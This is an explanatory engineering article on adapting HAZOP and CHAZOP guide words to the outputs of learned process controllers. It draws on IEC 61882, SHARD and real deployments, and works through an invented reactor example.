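# HAZOP and CHAZOP guide words for the outputs of learned process controllers

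## HAZOP guide words and learned process controllers

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method for working out in advance how a design could go wrong. A team of engineers and operators takes the design one piece at a time and combines a short list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", with the relevant quantities, such as flow or temperature. Combining "no" with "flow" gives "no flow", and the team then asks what could stop the flow and what would happen next. The method developed in the chemical industry, where it is still most firmly established. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, describe it as a cornerstone of the process hazard analysis required by US workplace safety rules and of the risk assessments required by Europe's Seveso directives on major accidents.

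For most of its history, HAZOP was applied to pipes, pumps and vessels, and later to the computers that controlled them by written rules. A few plants now use software that has learned how to set valves from data or from trial and error. A team can easily apply "more" or "late" to the software's numerical commands, but guide words describe deviations from what was intended, so their meaning is clear only when someone can say what the command should have been. For learned software, some analysts would keep the standard guide words, some would add new ones, some would change the quantities they apply to, and some would set them aside and start from the whole control loop.

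### How a HAZOP proceeds

HAZOP originated at ICI, the British chemical company. Pasman and Rogers date it to the early to mid-1960s and say that Trevor Kletz, later a prominent writer on process safety, was among the engineers present at the start. H. G. Lawley, also of ICI, introduced the method to a wider public in 1974 with an article on operability studies and hazard analysis.

The current general guide to HAZOP is IEC 61882, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its terms differ from those process engineers use because it also covers fields such as railways and emergency planning. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), a consultancy's white paper, matches the two sets of terms. A "part" in the standard is what process engineers call a "node", the section of the design under study at one time. "Properties"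 and "characteristics" are "parameters", and "controls", meaning measures that modify a risk, are "safeguards".

In an invented example, a pipe carries cooling water to a reactor. The team chooses the pipe as its node and writes down the design intent, which is to deliver 20 m³ of water an hour from the pump to the reactor's jacket. It combines a parameter, flow, with a guide word, "no", to get a deviation, no flow. The team then looks for possible causes, such as a stopped pump, a blocked strainer, or a hand valve left shut after maintenance. The consequence is that the reactor heats up. The team lists the safeguards already in place, perhaps a low-flow alarm and a standby pump, and judges whether they are good enough. If they are not, it records an action. It repeats these steps for each remaining guide word, then moves on to the next parameter. An open textbook from the University of Idaho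 describes the same procedure.

The IEC (2016) standard defines design intent as the designer's desired or specified range of behaviour, chosen so that the item meets its requirements. Because the intent is a range, a flow of 19 m³/h is not a deviation if the pipe may carry 18 to 22 m³/h.

The standard has seven basic guide words and four more that deal with clock time and sequence. The right-hand column below shows how all eleven apply to the invented pipe.

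| Guide word | Generic meaning in IEC 61882 | Example in the cooling-water pipe |
|---|---|---|
| No (or not) | Complete negation of the design intent | No water flows |
| More | Quantitative increase | Flow rises well above 20 m³/h |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Flow falls well below 20 m³/h |
| As well as | Qualitative modification or increase | Air travels along with the water |
| Part of | Qualitative modification or decrease | Water arrives without its corrosion inhibitor |
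| Reverse | Logical opposite of the design intent | Water runs back towards the pump |
| Other than | Complete substitution | A different liquid fills the pipe |
| Early | Relative to the clock time | Flow starts ahead of its scheduled time |
| Late | Relative to the clock time | Flow starts behind its scheduled time |
| Before | Relating to order or sequence | Flow starts before the operator has vented the jacket |
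| After | Relating to order or sequence | Flow starts after the reactant feed, when it should start first |

"Early" refers to clock time and "before" refers to the order of steps, so a pump that starts at the right minute but ahead of a step that should have come first is "before" but not "early".

Guide words and parameters form a grid, and IEC expects some cells to stay empty because not every combination describes something that could happen. In the University of Idaho's table of common pairs, flow pairs with all seven basic words, while temperature pairs only with high and low. The team can work through the grid by parameter or by word and should in principle get the same results. The study leader usually picks the worthwhile pairs beforehand to save time. Primatech supports this practice but warns that team members should be free to suggest other interpretations, both for completeness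 and because US regulators expect them to take part in every aspect of the study.

The IEC standard lets a team use its own guide words if the team chooses them before the examination begins. It also allows nodes other than equipment, such as individual signals in a control system, and counts data and software as "material" in the broad sense. A command from a neural network therefore qualifies as a node, although CHAZOP, the adaptation of HAZOP to control systems, gives some of the guide words special meanings.

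HAZOP has well-known weaknesses even on ordinary plant. Pasman and Rogers describe the sessions as slow, costly and so tiring that teams are usually advised to work only half a day at a time, and they note that no team can guarantee it has found everything. Guide words are meant to help experienced people think of possible causes, so a word that prompts no new ones is not useful, even if it fits the grid.

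The present list of guide words also predates the first reported case of a learned controller setting a chemical plant's valves directly, which came in 2022. The current edition of IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* dates from March 2016, and its catalogue page gives a stability date of 2028, until which the committee has decided to leave the contents unchanged.

### What makes a controller "learned"

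Every controller turns measurements into commands. The most common kind in process plants, the PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative), does so by a formula that fits on one line:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here u is the command and e is the error, the gap between the measured value and its target (the setpoint). The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. An engineer chooses the three constants. If a PID loop opens a cooling valve too far, the engineer has only a few things to check: the measurement, the setpoint, the constants and the valve itself.

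Model predictive control, the best-known form of advanced process control (APC), uses an explicit model of the process instead of the formula. At each step, the controller predicts how the plant would respond to various sequences of moves and selects the sequence that minimizes an objective function within stated limits. For a reactor with a target of 80 °C, the objective might be the sum of (predicted temperature − 80)² over the next hour, plus a penalty for large changes in the commands. The controller carries out only the first move, then takes fresh measurements and calculates again. An engineer cannot always predict the result, but can read the model, the objective and the limits.

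A learned controller maps measurements to commands, but nobody wrote the mapping down as rules. Developers either fit it to records, such as records of what skilled operators did, or obtain it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out commands, usually on a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards commands that bring higher rewards. If the mapping is a neural network, it is a function u = f(x; θ), where u is the command, x is the list of current and recent measurements, and θ is a set of weights, often many thousands. Most of the computation happens during training, and in the plant the network only evaluates the function.

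A HAZOP team can inspect a learned controller's reward and training data, as it can inspect the cost function in model predictive control. However, the individual weights do not correspond to anything an engineer would recognise, and no written rule specifies the command for a given set of measurements. A PID controller applies the same law at 80 °C and at 120 °C, while a network that was not trained on data at 120 °C still outputs a command there, which may be a poor one. The distinction between learned and conventional controllers is not perfectly sharp, since a predictive controller can use a learned model inside an explicit calculation.

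A learned controller rarely acts on the process alone. Its command may be a setpoint for a lower-level loop, where an ordinary PID controller moves the valve until the measured flow matches the setpoint, or it may be a valve position, with no other loop in between. Either way, the control system normally clamps the command between fixed upper and lower limits. Operators watch alarms and can switch the learned controller off. A separate safety instrumented system, with its own sensors and logic, takes the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit.

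*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, similarly distingu  the machine-learned component from an external safety mechanism, and both from safety-related systems that are independent of the machine-learning system. They cover the optimisation of plant operation as one of five uses. They also record that plant owners were wary of AI at the time. One owner said that, without a sufficient assessment of reliability, the company would leave only non-critical equipment to AI.

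### Learned controllers in working plants

The best-documented deployment is at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. The controller there sets two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber. It has to hold the liquid level steady while the column recovers as much waste heat as possible, which saves steam. A plant manager told a 2026 conference that neither PID nor advanced process control had managed this, and that operators were adjusting the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes (*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Control Global).

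The software comes from Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, and uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Its name suggests that it uses kernel methods, which learn from similarity to reference cases and are distinct from neural networks. This makes little difference to a HAZOP team, because the mapping was still learned through trial and reward. Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator, and operators then spent six months reviewing its proposed valve settings and typing in the ones they accepted. The controller wrote to the valves directly only after this review, and from 17 January to 21 February 2022 it ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of field testing. According to the plant, it has been in routine use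 for more than four years and has cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control.

The plant did not rely on the learned controller for safety. Rule-based limits constrained it, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it and return to conventional control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls several phone calls during the 35-day run from operators who asked whether they could stop the AI, because it could do things with the valves that they had not thought of. The staff came to regard those moves as good and even as something to learn from. This complicates looking for deviations by looking for surprising commands, because the surprising commands at Yokkaichi were correct, as far as anyone has reported. However, the accounts come from the vendor or were sponsored by it, and they do not report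 how many commands the rule-based limits cut short.

A larger deployment followed at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Yokogawa (2025) reported that several coordinated FKDPP agents now control acid gas removal at the plant, which uses an amine solution to wash hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. Yokogawa did not name the valves or setpoints that the agents command in its announcement. It reported initial savings of 10% to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power. Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases and integrated them with the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. With several agents running, one agent's commands affect the conditions that another must handle.

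Yokogawa has since begun selling learned control as a standard function of CENTUM, its main control system. The new version went on sale on 19 November 2026, according to the company's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). A machine-written French news summary, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), adds that the learned block runs in the same field controller as the ordinary loops and that the operator follows it from the usual console, much like a PID loop. This version also includes a learned estimator, which infers a concentration or a product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. A plant that used both functions would have learned software supplying measurements as well as commands.

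None of these controllers is a chatbot. In Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, a Yokogawa solutions architect said that generative AI could produce recommendations for operators but was not yet used for closed-loop control.

### An invented reactor

Published accounts of real deployments lack the detail needed for a full HAZOP, so the worked examples use an invented plant with invented numbers.

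A reactor makes a product by an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction. Cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel to keep the contents at 80 °C. A neural network reads the plant's measurements and writes two commands every 60 seconds.

| Command | Normal value | Clamp | Where the command goes | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed setpoint | 10 m³/h | 6 to 12 m³/h | To a flow loop, which moves the feed valve | More reactant enters, so the reaction gives off more heat |
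| Cooling valve position | 40% open | 20 to 90% open | Straight to the valve | More water flows through the jacket, so the reactor loses more heat |

Where overheating is the concern, the hazardous deviations are "more" for the feed command and "less" for the cooling command, because both raise the temperature. Each clamp limits its own command regardless of the other. A feed of 12 m³/h with the cooling valve 20% open therefore passes both clamps, although it combines the highest permitted feed with the weakest permitted cooling.

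An independent trip backs up the network. It is a small safety instrumented system with its own temperature sensor, and it stops the feed at 95 °C regardless of what the network commands. It does not control the cooling valve, and the reactant already in the vessel keeps reacting for a while after the feed stops.

The design intent of the feed command is to supply reactant at 6 to 12 m³/h, normally 10 m³/h, and no faster than the cooling can handle at 80 °C. The design intent of the cooling command is to keep the valve 20% to 90% open, normally 40%, so that the jacket removes heat as fast as the reaction produces it and the reactor stays at 80 °C.

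## How guide words were reinterpreted for computer control

Computers were setting setpoints and valve positions in chemical plants long before neural networks did. HAZOP teams therefore had to decide what "no", "more" and "reverse" mean when applied to a signal. They kept most of the guide words but changed what the words applied to. This work led to a separate study, CHAZOP (computer or control HAZOP), which covers the hardware, software and signals of a plant's control system.

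### What the plant study missed

In the late 1980s the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, began logging incidents that involved computer control. Jones reviewed the first fifty or so reports in *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant*, an HSE paper of the time. Only a tenth of the incidents were caused by faults in computer hardware. About half involved software, for example an unsuitable specification, a program whose writers had misunderstood the process, or an unauthorised change to the code. About a third involved confusion between the computer and its operators, and about a third involved maintenance (some incidents evidently had more than one cause). Fifty reports are too few for precise percentages, but they suggest that most of the problems lay outside the hardware.

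An ordinary HAZOP can easily hide such causes. A team that reaches "no flow" in a cooling pipe can write "control system fault" in the cause column without examining the fault further, and that entry would cover nearly everything Jones found.

Control computers also fail in ways that pipes do not. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) give the example of an input/output card, the circuit board that connects the computer to the plant's wiring. One failed card can cut off several control and information channels at once. If a single card carried both the feed and cooling commands in the invented reactor, its failure would freeze both. A team studying one command at a time would record two separate cases of "no" and might count each command as a safeguard against the loss of the other.

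In the first edition of its standard, published in 2001, the IEC acknowledged that HAZOP examines parts individually, while a serious hazard sometimes arises from the interaction of several parts. It suggested following up such cases with other methods, such as fault trees.

### The first adaptations

Pitblado and colleagues made an early proposal in 1989. According to the New South Wales Department of Planning, their study had three tiers, each with different guide words: a conventional HAZOP, then a computer HAZOP, then a "human factors" HAZOP. This division matches Jones's incidents fairly well, since it gives software and operators their own sessions.

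Andow wrote guidance for the HSE in 1991 on HAZOP procedures for computer-controlled plants. In 1992, Chudleigh and Catmur combined HAZOP with audit techniques to assess computer systems. Burns and Pitblado published a modified HAZOP for safety-critical systems in 1993.

The adaptation began with the drawings used in a study. A process HAZOP works from piping and instrumentation diagrams. For programmable electronic systems (the standards' name for computer-based control and protection systems), IEC (2001) listed data flow diagrams, state transition diagrams, timing diagrams and logic diagrams, among others. A data flow diagram shows which parts of a program pass information to which. A state transition diagram shows the modes a system can be in and what moves it from one to another. A node can then be an arrow between two boxes, and its parameters can be the value passed along the arrow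 and its arrival time.

The 2001 IEC edition described each part of a computer-based system as probably concerning information rather than material. The 2016 edition changed this slightly and refers instead to communication, interfaces and data processing. The newer wording suits a learned controller slightly better because it covers the calculation as well as the resulting message.

### SHARD and the shorter list

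Software engineers at the University of York went further and replaced the guide words. The fullest account of their method, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), is Pumfrey's doctoral thesis, *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (1999). He presents SHARD as a variant of the process industries' HAZOP, meant to find potentially hazardous behaviour in software while the design can still change.

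SHARD treats each information flow in a software design as a node and applies a few prompts to it. The table below shows SHARD's prompts with examples from the invented reactor.

| SHARD prompt | What goes wrong with the output | Example for the cooling command |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An expected output never arrives | No new position arrives, so the valve stays where it was |
| Commission | An output arrives that nobody wanted | The network writes a position after the operator has switched it off |
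| Early | The output arrives before it is due | The next minute's position arrives 30 seconds ahead |
| Late | The output arrives after it is due | The position arrives two minutes after the measurements behind it |
| Wrong value | The output arrives on time but is incorrect | The command is 25% open when the reaction needs 40% |

The prompts describe ways that any service can fail. Aerospace engineers were already using a similar but even shorter list in functional failure analysis, where they checked whether a function was absent when required, present when not intended, or incorrect.

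Most of HAZOP's standard guide words correspond to prompts in SHARD's list. "No" becomes omission, and "as well as" is close to commission. "Before" and "after" merge into early and late. "More", "less", "part of", "reverse" and "other than" all become wrong values. The shorter list is attractive for a controller that sends one number every 60 seconds, because almost anything that can happen to the number falls under one of the five prompts.

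But the list no longer distinguishes too much from too little. In the hypothetical reactor, too much cooling water wastes water and slows the reaction, while too little can overheat the vessel. A team using "more" and "less" has to consider the two cases separately, but a team using "wrong value" has to remember on its own that there are two.

SHARD partly makes up for this by dividing wrong values into coarse errors, which the receiving system could detect, and subtle ones, which it could not. For example, a command of 150% open is a coarse error because any range check will catch it, while a command of 25% is a subtle one because it is within the clamp limits and would be correct under other conditions.

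A running example in Pumfrey's thesis shows why the distinction is useful. He uses failure modes and effects analysis, an older method that starts from the failure of a component, to analyse a speed sensor in a car with an electronically controlled gearbox. If the sensor sends nothing, the computer always calculates a speed of zero and the gearbox may shift into too low a gear. If electrical noise adds false pulses, the calculated speed is too high and the gearbox may shift into too high a gear. The software can compare the speed with the engine's load, but Pumfrey notes that this check will not easily reveal the noise unless it is extreme.

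Pumfrey developed SHARD over a series of case studies. He compared the results with those of previous analyses in the second study and revised the guide words during the third. He also reports industrial trials. This is more testing than most guide-word lists receive, although Pumfrey was evaluating his own method. SHARD's five prompts were not meant to cover a whole control computer on their own, and he found that he also needed a second technique, Low-level Interaction Safety Analysis, for the ways software and the hardware running it can interfere with each other.

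### IEC's readings for programmable systems

IEC kept the full list of guide words. The 2001 edition of the standard has a table of example deviations that gives two interpretations of each guide word, one for the process industry and one for a programmable electronic system. A shortened version of the table is below.

| Guide word | Reading for process plant | Reading for a programmable electronic system |
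|---|---|---|
| No | No part of the intention happens, e.g. no flow | No data or control signal passes |
| More | A quantity is higher, e.g. temperature | Data passes at a higher rate than intended |
| Less | A quantity is lower, e.g. temperature | Data passes at a lower rate than intended |
| As well as | Impurities, or a second operation at the same time | An additional or spurious signal is present |
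| Part of | Only part of a transfer takes place | The data or control signals are incomplete |
| Reverse | Reverse flow or a reverse chemical reaction | Normally not relevant |
| Other than | Something else happens, e.g. transfer of the wrong material | The data or control signals are incorrect |
| Early | An operation happens too soon by the clock | Signals arrive too soon by the clock |
| Late | An operation happens too late by the clock | Signals arrive too late by the clock |
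| Before | A step comes too early in a sequence | Signals arrive too early in a sequence |
| After | A step comes too late in a sequence | Signals arrive too late in a sequence |

Eight of the eleven readings carry over with little change. "Reverse" is dropped, and "more" and "less" change meaning entirely. "More" means a higher temperature on the process side but a higher data rate on the computer side, so in the invented reactor it would mean a feed command every 30 seconds instead of every 60. A command of 12 m³/h in place of 10 m³/h would fall under "other than" instead of "more", because IEC puts every incorrect signal there, whether too high, too low or meaningless.

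This would be a poor way to study a controller whose main hazard is a plausible but wrong number, but the IEC standard does not require it, because its readings are only examples. Under the standard, teams should define and document their own interpretation of each combination, and list every sensible interpretation when there are several. According to the standard, a guide word can also be too general to focus a study. This applies to "other than" when it has to cover every wrong value. A team could therefore read "more" as both "too often" and "too high" and still follow the standard.

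"Reverse" is harder to dismiss as irrelevant, because IEC's generic meaning for the word is the logical opposite of the design intent, and a control signal can be that. For example, a command might close the cooling valve further as the reactor warms up. The same fault occurs in conventional loops when an engineer sets a controller to act in the wrong direction. IEC presumably considered the word irrelevant because data does not run backwards along a wire as water can through a pipe.

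Another example in the same edition shows what a team might lose by striking out "reverse" beforehand. For the signal that starts the general alarm on an offshore platform, the worksheet entry under "reverse" records that the system has no "all clear" and lists developing one as an action. The word seems meaningless for this signal because an alarm cannot be un-sounded.

The 2016 edition of IEC's standard still has a table of example deviations under the same title. Its foreword lists two significant technical changes since 2001: revised terminology and an improved case study of a HAZOP on a procedure. Neither change is a reason to expect that the 2016 edition interprets "reverse" differently.

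### The words at work on a control device

IEC's worked examples do not always agree with its table. The most detailed electronics example is a piezo valve, whose ceramic element lengthens when it holds an electrical charge. Charging the element closes the valve, discharging it opens the valve, and if the charge does not change, the valve stays as it is. The valve sprays a flammable and explosive liquid into a reaction vessel, so a failure to close is serious.

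The node is the circuit that charges the element. Its design intent is to transfer a defined quantity of charge so that the valve closes at a defined time. The worksheet, dated November 1997, applies four guide words to the charge:

- With "no", no charge reaches the valve, perhaps because of a power cut, a failed converter or a broken wire. The valve stays open and reactive liquid runs into the vessel. The team finds no safeguard, calls the situation unacceptable, and asks for a design change, a high-level alarm and a test routine.
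- With "more", excess charge damages the valve or closes it too early.
- With "less", the valve closes too late.
- With "as well as", the transistor that charges the valve and the one that discharges it both conduct at once, so the valve does not close. Since small differences may be harmless, someone has to define how much is acceptable.

Here "more" means a larger quantity, as it would for a pipe, and does not refer to data rates. An error in quantity also causes a timing error, because the amount of charge determines when the valve closes. A team that had recorded "more" and "late" as separate problems would need to link them.

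The circuit carries out a command from elsewhere. The design intent mentions control signals to the transistors, but the worksheet covers only the charge. The example doesn't address why the controller commanded the valve to close at that moment, or whether it should have. Applied to the invented reactor, the piezo study would cover the cooling valve's actuator but not the network.

A second example applies the guide words to an input to the computer in an automatic train protection system. The input comes from a tachometer, which measures speed from the rotation of the wheels. With "no", the wheels lock and the tachometer may show zero speed while the train is still sliding. With "as well as", wheel spin produces several speeds at once, and the consequence column records that the system may act on the wrong speed. For an ordinary computer, the team can then look up which action the program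 takes at that speed.

### Two depths of study

A full CHAZOP takes time, and many plants have control systems simple enough to study within the main HAZOP. *Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study*, a chapter in the Institution of Chemical Engineers' guide to the method, therefore describes two levels of study. An enhanced HAZOP is still a study of the plant, but it covers the computer in more detail than usual. A CHAZOP is a separate, full examination of the computer system.

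The New South Wales Department of Planning offers a similar choice. It suggests a separate study where the computer and its instruments are complex enough, and says this is particularly valuable when a contractor has supplied the controls as a package, because the study also teaches the rest of the team how the system works. A learned controller bought from a supplier seems to meet both conditions. Whether or not the study is separate, the Department considers the plant's HAZOP incomplete until the team has reviewed the electronics by CHAZOP or an equivalent technique.

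For single signals, practitioners often set the standard words aside and consider how instruments actually fail. They ask whether a signal could fail low, fail high, freeze, drift, or turn into nonsense. "Freeze" and "drift" are useful additions because the eleven standard words do not bring them to mind. A frozen temperature reading is not "no" signal, since a number still arrives on time, and it is neither "more" nor "less" until the real temperature moves away from it.

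Suppose the reactor's thermometer sticks at 80 °C while the contents warm to 90 °C. With a PID controller, an engineer can work out the result on paper. The measured error stays at zero, so the controller holds the valve where it is and the temperature keeps rising until the independent trip stops the feed at 95 °C. With the network, the engineer can only run the case to find out, and the result may depend on the other measurements at the time.

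### Questions drawn from incidents

A study team can work from a list of questions instead of guide words. In the mid-1990s Chung and Broomfield drew up such a list from reports of incidents on computer-controlled plant.

The two approaches have different strengths. Every question on such a list comes from a real event, so a team wastes little time on combinations that never occur. The list can also lead the team to causes that no property of a signal would suggest. The HSE's next analysis of its own reports, summarised by Jones in *Computers in Chemical Plant*, sorted causes under eight headings. The largest, at over 30%, was poor safety integrity, such as a lack of back-up or safety devices. Poor maintenance came next at over 15%, followed by badly specified requirements, poor design and poorly controlled modifications at over 10% each. These are failures in how people specify, build and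 maintain a system, and a team applying "more", "less" and "late" to a valve command could miss all of them.

An incident list covers only what has already gone wrong somewhere, while guide words can also lead reviewers to failures that haven't happened yet, which is a large part of their appeal for new technology. Learned controllers have been setting valves in chemical plants only since 2022, so there has been little time to build up a comparable file of incident reports. Most of the older questions about wiring, maintenance and modifications would still apply, because a learned controller runs on the same kind of equipment, but there would be very little incident history for the network itself.

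### Someone who knows what the program should do

All these methods need a person who can say what the output should have been. Applying SHARD's "commission" requires someone to know when an output is unwanted. IEC's reading of "other than" as an incorrect signal requires a correct signal for comparison, and the piezo example depends on a charge and a closing time that an engineer had defined.

Conventional control systems usually have a designer who can explain how a deviation can occur and how the system will respond, and the IEC standard includes this role in the HAZOP team. The standard also leaves verification of the design intent outside the study. The leader should make sure that the intent is correct and complete before the team begins, which is reasonable when the control logic began as a written specification.

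Jones, writing around 1991, about the time of Andow's guidance, saw that this might not last. He observed that one could in theory follow a conventional program through its ladder logic, the rung-by-rung diagrams in which engineers write control rules. He was less comfortable with expert systems and artificial intelligence, which relied on inferences and weighted preferences, and he mentioned with some scepticism the "neural computers" that people were promising next. He advised asking on what basis such a system drew its inferences and by what standard its values had been assigned.

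For the hypothetical reactor, the engineer who trained the network could answer part of that question from the reward and the training data, but would have no rule for checking whether the cooling valve should be 25% open at a given moment.

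## The case for keeping the standard words

There is a good argument for keeping the standard guide words if someone can say what each command at the invented reactor should be. We leave aside for now the awkward question of where that value comes from. We can judge the argument fairly by trying every guide word on the reactor.

### Why the old list may be enough

A HAZOP team can study a controller without a theory of how it fails, because the team starts from the deviation. In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst must know how a component fails before starting, as IEC explains in comparing the two methods. A feed setpoint that is too high is the same deviation, and heats the reactor just as much, whether it comes from a mistyped constant, a failed card or a badly trained network. This helps with neural networks, whose failures engineers understand less well than those of pumps.

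For the value of a single numerical command at one moment, "no", "more" and "less" cover all possible deviations, as IEC expects a team's guide words to do. Let u be the command, u* the intended command and δ the tolerance around it. Either no command arrives ("no"), u is above u* + δ ("more"), u is below u* − δ ("less"), or u is close enough to u* to be acceptable. These are the only four cases, whatever the fault inside the network.

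Plant teams also know the words already. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' guidance *Effective revalidation of risk assessments*, a traditional HAZOP done well produces a robust and thorough analysis of failure scenarios. A plant that adds a learned controller probably has a HAZOP on file, with a row for "less cooling flow" and its consequences. If the new study also records "less" for the cooling command, the team can link the two rows and spend its time on causes. New guide words would make that link harder to see.

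Changing the list also has drawbacks. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), which adapts the method to software diagrams of robots working near people, warns that results become questionable when a study has too many or too few guide words. It adds that no systematic method exists for adapting the words to a new field, so the outcome depends on the expertise of whoever does it. According to IEC, a guide word that is too specific can narrow the discussion.

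Some work on machine learning uses the standard guide words. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) gives "too much", "too little" and "no" as examples, and pairs HAZOP with fault trees, which trace how component failures combine into a system failure. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), Qi, Conmy and colleagues studied an underwater vehicle that finds its own dock. They expected most of the standard words to still apply, and largely followed ordinary HAZOP when analysing the vehicle as a whole.

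This gives little support for using the standard words on a process controller. Qi and colleagues also called the existing words "unproven for use in ML applications", and described conventional HAZOP and CHAZOP as obsolete for systems that learn. Their example covers only the vehicle's perception software, which locates the dock from camera images. The wider project used reinforcement learning to plan the vehicle's motion, which is much closer to setting a valve, but they omitted this for lack of space.

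### The deviations written as conditions

To apply the words consistently, a team needs to define what each one means for a command. The definitions below are illustrative. Time t is measured in the network's one-minute cycles. The actual move, Δu, is the new command minus the previous one. The intended move, Δu*, is the intended new command minus the same previous command. The tolerance δ is 0.5 m³/h for the feed and 3 percentage points for the cooling valve.

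| Guide word | Condition on the command |
|---|---|
| No | No u(t) arrives, or u(t) = u(t − 1) although the intended move is larger than δ |
| More | u > u* + δ |
| Less | u < u* − δ |
| Reverse | Δu and Δu* have opposite signs, and both are larger than δ in size |
| As well as | One command makes its intended move, and the other moves when it should stay still |
| Part of | Both commands should move, but only one does |
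| Other than | u is the intended command for a different situation, such as another product |
| Early | u(t) = u*(t + τ): the right command comes τ minutes too soon |
| Late | u(t) = u*(t − τ): the right command comes τ minutes too late |
| Before | A command makes its move ahead of one that should precede it |
| After | A command makes its move behind one that should follow it |

### No command, or no change

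"No" covers two different faults, and a third case that looks like a fault but is not one.

When no message arrives, the receiving system can detect this within a minute or two and then hold the valve at its last position, move it to a preset one, or hand control to an ordinary loop. Engineers have to choose the response in advance. Holding the valve at 40% is harmless while the reactor stays at 80 °C, but not while it is warming.

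A frozen value is harder to spot. Messages keep arriving on time, each with a command of 40%, while the reactor warms to 84 °C and the valve should be 55% open. But a steady run of 40% commands can also be correct. If the reactor is stable at 80 °C, the network may be recalculating every minute and getting 40% each time.

Nobody can tell the frozen value from the valid decision by the messages alone. A counter in each message would reveal a program that had stopped, but a running network can also hold the valve still for a bad reason. Suppose its developers wanted to reduce valve wear and trained the network with a reward of −(temperature − 80)² − 2 × (size of the valve move) each minute. At 84 °C, the temperature term lowers the reward by 16 points every minute. Opening the valve by 15 percentage points lowers it by 30 points once. Moving the valve gives a higher total reward over several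 minutes, but a network that learned to weigh mainly the next minute's reward would leave the valve where it is.

In the underwater example, Qi and colleagues paired "no" with "action" to describe a vehicle that drifts in the current and may enter an unsafe area. They distinguished a brief loss of camera data from a permanent one and listed different remedies, such as keeping a safe distance for the first and monitoring the camera's health for the second. A process team could make the same distinction for a temperature sensor, but it would not help with the network above, which receives good data and still does nothing.

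### Too much and too little

For "more", the intended feed is 10 m³/h and the network sends 11.8 m³/h. That is well above the tolerance limit of 10.5 m³/h, and if all the extra reactant reacts, the reactor has to shed about 18% more heat. The clamp does not reduce the flow, because its upper limit is 12 m³/h.

A larger command would make little difference. If the network sent 30 m³/h, the clamp would cut it to 12 m³/h, which is still "more". The clamp removes an excess completely only when its upper limit is within tolerance of the intended command, that is, when u_max ≤ u* + δ. For the feed, the intended command must therefore be at least 11.5 m³/h. The clamp protects less as the intended command falls. If the plant should be running at 7 m³/h, the clamp still lets through 12 m³/h, which is 71% too much.

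One likely cause is a situation outside the training data, such as a heatwave that warms the cooling water to 26 °C when it never rose above 20 °C in the data. Martin's *Designing Neural Network Gain Models That Extrapolate for NMPC* calls failure to extrapolate historically the best-known drawback of neural networks in process control. The paper is about networks that model a process for nonlinear model predictive control (NMPC), not ones that issue commands. Martin's remedy was to combine a network with physical equations, use the combined model to generate data beyond the normal operating range, and train a second network on those data.

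A command of 11.8 m³/h looks reasonable, so it is less likely to attract attention than an outlandish one. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, a 2022 study of road vehicles, Molloy and McDermid note that learned models are often over-confident on inputs that were rare in training. Their examples concern object recognition, where a model usually outputs a confidence figure, whereas a valve command typically comes without one.

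For "less", the network sends a cooling command of 25% when the reactor needs 40%, perhaps because its training data came from a clean jacket. Deposits have since built up on the jacket wall, so the same flow of water removes less heat. The clamp doesn't block the command because it allows anything down to 20%.

The danger of too little cooling depends on the chemistry. A teaching module from the University of Michigan (2021) models the reactions at T2 Laboratories, a Florida chemical maker whose reactor exploded in 2007. The intended reaction and a second one both release heat, but the second becomes significant only at high temperatures. With such chemistry, a few minutes of too little cooling can start a reaction that the normal cooling was not designed to handle.

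A team should also examine the other two combinations, less feed and more cooling, even though they seem only to reduce production. A reactor that runs too cold can accumulate unreacted material, which then reacts all at once when the temperature recovers.

### A move in the wrong direction

When the reactor warms from 80 to 84 °C, the valve should open from 40% to 55%, but the network closes it to 33%. The intended move is +15 points and the actual move is −7, so the guide word "reverse" applies, although IEC's table for computer systems lists it as normally irrelevant.

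The clamp allows 33%. If the network closes the valve by another 7 points each minute, the next command is 26%. The one after that is 19%, which the clamp raises to its lower limit of 20%, so the jacket then gets the least water the clamp permits.

A network can learn to move a valve in the wrong direction from accurate records. If a PID loop used to control the temperature, it opened the valve whenever the reactor was hot, to cool it, so the records associate an open valve with a hot reactor. A model fitted carelessly to those records may predict that opening the valve raises the temperature. If developers then use the model as a simulator for reinforcement learning, the controller that scores best on it will close the valve to cool the reactor. A model can reproduce past temperatures closely and still be wrong about the effect of moving the valve.

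The error may also affect only part of the operating range. A PID controller that acts in the wrong direction does so at every temperature, and engineers usually notice on the first day. A network could act correctly at 80 °C and in reverse only between 82 and 86 °C with a high feed rate, so a test at normal conditions would not reveal the error.

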